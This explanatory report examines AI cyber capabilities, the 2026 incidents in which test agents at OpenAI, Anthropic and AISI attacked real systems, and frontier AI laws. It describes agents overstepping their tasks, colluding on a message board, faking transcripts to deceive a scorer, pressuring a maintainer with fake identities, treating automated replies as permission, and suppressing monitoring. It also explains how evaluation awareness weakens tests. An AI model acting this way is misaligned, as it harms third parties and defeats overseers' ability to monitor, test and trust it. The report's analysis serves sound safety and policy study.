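Defenders at least know where to start. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. Defenders can also respond while an attack is under way. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, dismisses Amodei's fear of a botnet taking over the internet as "not a credible warning", because Amodei doesn't explain how the botnet would persist or escape law enforcement.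 Amodei's argument does have that gap, but this doesn't mean a swarm of agents would fail.

### What limits criminals

Making money from a break-in may be harder for cybercriminals than breaking in. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that most cybercriminals are "surprisingly low-tech" and that "the barrier is monetization, not exploitation". After breaking into a company, a gang still has to turn its access into money, for example by negotiating a ransom and moving the payment without getting caught. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), a post by Cambridge security researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that criminals already buy many of the necessary services from specialists, including help with cashing out, and that much of this work is tedious.

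Suppose a gang can break into ten companies a month but has time to extort only two. A model that lets it break into a hundred won't increase its income much unless the model also speeds up the extortion. The model might, since language models are good at writing messages. Break-ins do damage even when nobody pays, because the victim has to shut down and clean its systems.

Attackers appear to be using AI more. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers made money.

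If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about criminals, motive matters in a way that the table doesn't show. The difficulty of collecting a ransom doesn't slow down an agent that breaks into a company to finish its task, or a state that wants to cut off a city's water. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, but this forecast is about actors who already have hostile goals, and an overstepping agent may have none.

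An organisation that criminals ignored because it had little money may therefore need better defences than its record of attacks suggests. It would use the same passkeys and security patches as a bank, but a government's view of who is likely to attack, and why, affects which organisations the government helps first.

### How much time access limits buy

A developer can keep a dangerous function from criminals only until they can get it elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated how long that takes by matching open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese,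 trailed by five months on the short tasks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its weights became public. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older than Kimi K3, had averaged 16, so this result fits the July estimate.

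If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one during 2027. AISI doesn't know whether open-weight developers can match the recent jumps in ability, so the lag could be longer this time. On ExploitBench, the best models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

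In four to seven months, an organisation that takes eight days to install each round of repairs could complete 15 to 26 rounds, but one that takes 50 days could complete only two to four. Replacing an old industrial system could easily take longer than that. If the lag holds as models improve, though, defenders with access to the best closed models will stay several months ahead of criminals who rely on open ones.

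That lead is useful only if defenders can use those models. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to hinder some legitimate security work at first. It is giving the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If a hospital's security contractor has to wait four months for approval, the hospital may get little or no benefit from the lead.

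### When good behaviour is the evidence

Testers can measure how well refusals work against criminals by sending a model requests it should refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's rate is a large improvement, although more than one request in twelve still got through. The protection also ends if someone else obtains the model's weights.

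An agent may overstep its task without ever receiving a harmful request, so developers have to test whether it stays within the task. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the behaviour it was testing for, but weaker evidence about a model that hides its aims, because outside testers found that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A model that attacked whenever it failed to notice a test would probably have been caught, but a model that attacked only when it was sure nobody was watching would still have passed.

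Monitoring has a similar weakness. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which could make its misbehaviour harder to catch. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's. If the second model receives half as many flags, it is misbehaving as often as the first. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including the tests with the security systems, which record the model's actions. Astra evaded the monitors in some other tests, but mostly after OpenAI had told it to, so those results show that it can evade monitors, not that it tends to.

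Patching, identity checks, access limits and the protection of weights need no theory of alignment, because engineers can test each of them by attacking the system. A model can also refuse criminals' requests, and monitoring can catch an agent that writes its plans down openly, without such a theory. To work against a model that hides its aims, refusals and monitoring need the part of the theory that explains when training produces such a model and how to detect it. Until researchers have that explanation, a developer can't rely on a clean test record alone when deciding how much of its network a model may reach.

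## What the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, some tests of dangerous models caused the kind of harm that the testing was meant to prevent. AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their instructions and acted against real people and organisations. Alignment researchers and computer security practitioners drew different lessons from these incidents.

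News reports called the agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticises the word for making software sound human. The writer Samuel Hammond would reserve the word for an AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. By that standard, the agents in these incidents were only misbehaving.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack and bring back a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the company ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents' harmful activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played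 a smaller part.

The test's makers unintentionally included some impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board from 8 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

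The agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way, although OpenAI had never switched on that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

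OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Stealing an answer differs in an important way from already having it and wanting to look honest, because an agent doing the latter is trying to deceive its assessor. About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. In every case the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering transcripts wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

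The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Many joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* noted that at least one agent refused to join and called the activity malicious.

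Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a storage service and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Separately, agents compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and OpenAI did not ask outsiders to investigate that incident. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, finds the compromise at OpenAI more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

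OpenAI had missed two chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests two days later.

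Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its own agents' involvement only on 20 July, after an alert about other activity in its systems, and told the public a day later. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyse the attack because it ran into safeguards on American models.

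The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and warn that it missed some of the tampering. OpenAI's terms also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. The two readings of the incident differ most on these questions.

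### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the prompt said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment supplied by Irregular gave them access.

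The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal prototype, the newest of the three, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show a trend.

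AISI had its own incident in late July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

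This wasn't an escape, because AISI had allowed internet access. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity, and had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the challenge without exceeding its scope. But in some runs an agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt explains only part of what happened.

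### Misaligned agents or careless companies

In *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander interprets the incident as a case of misalignment. He accepts that a hacking test suggests hacking and that OpenAI had removed some safeguards. But he thinks it misses the point to say that the agents were only doing what they were told. The AI in the best-known thought experiment about misalignment also does what it was told when it converts the whole world into paperclips, because its instructions were to make as many as possible. Alexander argues that when companies train agents by rewarding success, the agents learn to pursue success in ways nobody intended.

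He wrote before the outside investigation and assumed that the agents wanted the answer key. The investigators found that the agents already had the answers and were working on how to get credit for them, which, if anything, strengthens his case.

The best evidence for the alignment reading comes from OpenAI's review of its own training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The studies of reward hacking that Uuk and colleagues reviewed relied partly on artificial training, so evidence from a company's ordinary training is considerably better.

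The problem extends beyond OpenAI. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

Security practitioners put more weight on the precautions that companies neglected. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call the incidents "primarily a security story" and say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

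OpenAI's later experiments suggest that safeguards can help. When its agents ran with the instructions and software that customers get, their tendency to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. An automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it was tested on. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

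Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that would attack outside systems may not be enough in a large test. If 1% of 20,000 agents would do so, the reduction would leave two instead of 200. Two could do much less than 200, but in July one agent set up the main message board and hundreds of others joined in, so a developer would still need to keep those two from recruiting the rest.

Taking precautions is also harder than the security reading may suggest. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all know a lot about computer security, yet all made mistakes. AISI made another in its Zero Energy test, where the models started with more access than it intended. Mathur reports that AISI had turned the internet off for that test, so one precaution held when another failed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and here they disagree with practitioners who think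 ordinary security methods are enough.

The two readings of the July attack are compatible, because misalignment helps explain why the agents attacked and poor security helps explain why they succeeded. OpenAI accepts both explanations in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says the agents were operating under reduced safeguards.

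### What to expect from later models

People disagree more sharply about what will happen when developers test more capable models in well-secured settings. The share of runs with an incident is the share in which an agent attempts something seriously out of bounds, multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. If agents make such attempts in 30% of runs and 0.1% of attempts succeed, a developer should expect three incidents in 10,000 runs.

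On the security reading, developers can keep *s* low because good isolation and monitoring will stop nearly all attempts, even if agents keep trying. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this only if companies keep investing in control.

On the alignment reading, *a* will stay high as long as training rewards success by any means, and *s* will rise as agents become more capable. If *s* rises to 1%, the three incidents become 30. Cutting *a* from 30% to 3% would bring the number back to three, so better alignment would help even a developer who relies on security.

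The calculation treats *a* and *s* as independent, but an agent that could tell when nobody was watching might try only when it was likely to succeed. The developer would then see few attempts and would be wrong to conclude that few would get through. This is why alignment researchers worry about models learning to reason covertly. The July agents give that worry only limited support, because they wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer.

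The two camps also disagree about how close the July attack came to disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan think the agents were far from causing serious harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody has shown whether the same agents would have pursued a more destructive goal.

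The cooperation among the agents is a more specific reason for concern. Kokotajlo had expected them to be more selfish and more willing to report each other. The AI Futures Project's own plan relies on AIs from different companies and countries to monitor one another. Most of the agents in the July incident were copies of one model, so it is strong evidence against using copies to monitor each other, but much weaker evidence about monitors with different training.

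### The September simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran a further test in which language models simulated a cyber evaluation and everything the agent could reach, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI asked the model only to complete the evaluation and had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

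AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the evaluation without being asked. It looked especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

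Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company could use this habit by blocking the action until a person answers the request.

These results are evidence against the hope that newer models will stay within bounds simply because they follow instructions better. But completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may reflect Astra's greater ability. AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is less likely to explain the whole gap.

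The simulation provides little evidence about whether security measures would hold. The classifiers were off, so it measured what Astra attempted when nothing intervened, which is close to *a*, and could not measure *s*. OpenAI designed those classifiers to block exactly this behaviour, so a supporter of the security reading can accept every number in the test and still expect a well-protected model to do no damage. AISI says that isolation and monitoring may also be needed, but that both could become less reliable as models improve.

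The test has a weakness even as a measure of attempts, because Astra may have spotted signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently than it would in real life. AISI calls this the main limitation. A model that notices such signs might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects it is being assessed.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that in tests of realistic browsing and workplace settings, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, although OpenAI's more detailed system card included them.

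Both sets of results could be right, because a model can behave well at an office task and badly in a difficult hacking test. A model then has no single value of *a*, so a developer can't assume that a measurement from one setting holds in another. AISI based its scenarios on past incidents, and says that finding failures which earlier models never showed remains an open problem. A settled theory of alignment would help testers decide where to look for such failures.

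### What each side would do

Neither camp has published a complete list of responses, so some entries in this table are inferences from its view of the incidents.

| Response | Alignment reading | Security reading | On both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate tests and monitor them as they run | Necessary, but may fail against stronger models | The main remedy | Yes |
| Disclose incidents | Shows what models try to do | Shows which precautions failed | Yes |
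| Bring in outside investigators | To find out how training produced the behaviour | To find out why staff missed the warnings | Yes, with different questions |
| Make companies liable for their agents | Helps, but can't repair a catastrophe | Gives companies a reason to take precautions | Yes, with different hopes |
| Stop training from rewarding cheating | Central | Helpful, but less urgent than control | Yes, with different priority |
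| Slow the training of stronger models | Needed until researchers can make them safe | Not needed if developers can contain them | No |

OpenAI's plan includes better isolation, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. A company can start on most of these measures without choosing an interpretation of the incidents. AISI did this with its own tests when it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

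AI developers need outside pressure to disclose incidents. Independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had been using a German website as a message board since May, and that the company appeared to know but had never said so. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that works on securing advanced AI, told NPR that the public depends on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that developers have done neither.

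An outside investigation is useful on either reading if investigators can ask enough questions. METR wants them to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that this could take weeks or months, far longer than the six days at OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter proposed a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents and give them the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

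Liability is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's main proposals. If OpenAI had to pay for what its agents did to Hugging Face, it would have a stronger reason to act on the next alarm. That works for damage a company can pay for. Someone who expects an AI takeover will also support liability but won't rely on it, because there may be no courts after a takeover.

Whether to slow training is the policy question that depends most on how one interprets the incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan would use standards for how companies are run to "pace the frontier", so they accept some delay while a company gets its precautions in order. Kokotajlo and others who fear misalignment want a slowdown that good precautions alone would not end.

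The same disagreement affects how people judge OpenAI's decision on 25 July to stop all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. If the main fault lay in one unusually persistent model and a badly protected test, the decision removes much of the danger. Kokotajlo compares the decision to Jurassic Park announcing that it has shot the raptor that ate a worker. If ordinary training produced the behaviour, OpenAI could produce it again in the next model.

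## Whether laws can set thresholds without a theory of alignment

A legal threshold is the point at which a duty begins. Lawmakers can set it at an amount of harm, such as 50 deaths, or at a model's ability to do something, such as take over a company's network without help. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had adopted rules for the most capable models without waiting for a settled theory of alignment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law a year after vetoing an earlier bill on catastrophic AI risks.

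### What the four sets of rules cover

The three American laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. In the text of California's SB 53, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

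- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The same list appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

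These laws define loss of control without specifying a cause. A model might evade its developer because of a software bug, a careless instruction or a hidden aim, and the definition would cover all three. Officials can therefore apply it without agreeing on how misalignment arises.

Whether the cyber entry applies depends on how closely anyone supervises the model, not on intent to harm. It covers an agent that attacks a hundred hospitals, either on its own initiative or because a criminal set it loose. But it apparently leaves out a gang that directs a model step by step, because people are then overseeing the attack.

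In Europe, the AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that these companies can voluntarily use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's section on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The cyber offence category covers models that make large attacks easier for malicious people, so it includes attacks in which people closely supervise the model.

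The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions causes such as misalignment, deception and self-replication only as things the risk "may emerge from", so a company that thinks misalignment is a confused idea still has to assess whether it could shut its model down.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main developers covered | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside checks |
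|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Published in July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators test models, with some exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 15 days | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
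| New York RAISE Act | Enforcement starts in January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that New York's governor signed the rewritten act on 27 March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the rewrite delayed enforcement. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audits as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the Act and its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe.

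All four use computing power to decide which models to cover, although this measure is a rough guide to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected the rules to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. SB 53, by contrast, states that smaller or older models may one day be dangerous enough to need a separate law. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

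### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion reflect a judgement about how much harm is intolerable, not a theory of how AI causes it. People can share that judgement whatever they think about alignment. Researchers have begun to use the figures too. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describes a "pre-mortem" from Harvard's Belfer Center, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. Casper and his co-authors chose a terrorist attack that used AI and, to match the laws, set the minimum harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

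Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He says that training away an open model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models altered in this way. This is a problem for the state laws because they place their duties on the original developer, who can assess an open-weight model before release but can't monitor the people who download it.

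A harm threshold is easier to apply to a disaster than to a warning sign. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it as a "critical safety incident" only if it fell into the one category that requires no injury or large loss. That category covers cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

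Lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualifies. The agents faked entries in their transcripts to fool the automated scorer, and the test was designed to bring out hacking rather than deception. But somebody would have to decide whether the attack made a later catastrophe more likely. The alignment and security readings imply different answers, so applying the law here requires part of a theory of alignment, even though its definition of loss of control doesn't.

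The EU Code largely avoids this question because it requires a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A signatory that recognised its own agents' involvement on 20 July, as OpenAI did, would have had to file that report by 25 July.

### If-then commitments

A rule that applies only after serious harm has occurred comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, so policymakers also want thresholds based on what models can do. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a stated safeguard must be in place once a model reaches a stated capability. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer delays the model.

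Holden Karnofsky set out how to choose these capabilities, which he calls tripwires, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria:

1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would endanger society.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards, since easy ones need no advance commitment.
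3. Without them, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
5. The capability might emerge fairly soon.

He suggested six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making and releasing one, and giving a moderately resourced state far more damaging weapons. Two concern cyberattack: greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. None of the six refers to a model's goals, although automated AI research matters a great deal to people who fear loss of control.

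Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, a model might guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but developers can design cheaper ones around it. Failing a cheaper test should be strong evidence that a model would also fail the limit eval. AISI's Zero Energy simulation comes close to a limit eval for cyberattack, and two OpenAI models passed it within two years of Karnofsky's paper.

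Karnofsky thought companies shouldn't wait for a consensus on where to put the tripwires before committing to safeguards, because they weren't waiting for one before building stronger models. That is a good answer to anyone who would postpone safeguards but not models. It doesn't show that any particular tripwire is in the right place, and Karnofsky expected people to revise his.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

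By December 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published their own if-then commitments. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model rated High, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For a model rated Critical, meaning one that could open up new routes to severe harm, it also needed safeguards during development.

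In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, then released Astra but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

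The higher rating changed what both OpenAI's own staff and its customers could do. This matters because the July attack came from models that the company was still testing. OpenAI also imposed the stricter controls before it was certain about the rating. A threshold can work this way without a settled theory of alignment if the developer has to act whenever it cannot rule out the danger.

The weak point was deciding when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI released Astra without its outside testers' assurance that the model was safe. A commitment can specify the capability precisely and still leave the developer to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough.

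A company can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version in force since February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition depends on competitors' progress, so a settled theory of alignment wouldn't make it easier to meet.

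State law now makes developers' safety promises partly binding. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It can still weaken the framework, but after any material change it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Where a theory comes back in

The state laws also leave the capability thresholds to developers, who must describe how they define and assess them. The EU Code goes further and requires a company to define measurable tiers of capability for each of four named risks, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. But the company still decides how good at hacking, for example, a model must be to enter a tier.

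To set a threshold for a capability, lawmakers need to know what the capability would lead to. Suppose a model completes 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. How dangerous that is depends on who will have the model, which networks they can reach and whether anyone will notice them. Security engineers call a description of these conditions a threat model. The EU Code requires companies to write threat models and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, although a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

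A threat model for cyberattacks or biological weapons can start with a criminal or terrorist whose aims are familiar, but one for loss of control may have to start with an AI that evades its developer. A theory of alignment would explain when and why an AI would do that.

A developer can set a risk tier without a theory of alignment by assuming the worst about how a model will behave. For example, it might define a tier by a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server and keep running, and treat any model that can do this as though it would. The Code allows this because it requires tiers to refer to capabilities but not to propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave.

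The assumption causes little trouble while few models have the ability. Once every new model has it, the tier no longer separates a model that tries to escape once in a thousand tasks from one that never tries. The developer then has to apply its strictest safeguards to both, or find evidence about how each behaves. The Code's broad list of propensities to consider includes misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "colluding" with other AI models, which the Code listed a year before OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board.

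### Tests that models recognise

That evidence is weaker if the model can recognise a test, as Astra often could. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% in their tests. Astra's rate of around half comes from different tests, so the figures don't form a single trend, but they suggest the problem has grown.

A simple calculation shows how much it matters. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and never sees a dangerous action, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only the unrecognised tests count as evidence:

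| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Highest rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,800 | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| 20.6% | 7,940 | 3.8 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 95% | 500 | 60 in 10,000 |

On this arithmetic, the rise from 2% to 20.6% makes little difference, and a developer could make up for it by running a quarter more tests. But the average doesn't show which tests the model recognises. An unguarded chance to escape may look like a trap, while an office task looks much like real work. If the model recognises 20% of all tests but 95% of those that offer an escape, the evidence is weakest on escape, where it is needed most. The developer may not know the true share, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

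The EU Code lists a model's ability to know when it is being evaluated among the capabilities that can create risk, and tells companies to minimise deception during tests. It also asks them to give a sufficient number of outside evaluators access to the model's chain of thought, where one is available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, companies must keep monitoring the model, which provides evidence from real use.

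Monitoring also has limits. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the California attorney general's summary of two OpenAI reports from autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

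### Safety cases

Regulators can deal with imperfect tests by requiring developers to spell out what they infer from them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The EU Code requires something similar without using the name. Before releasing a model, a company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

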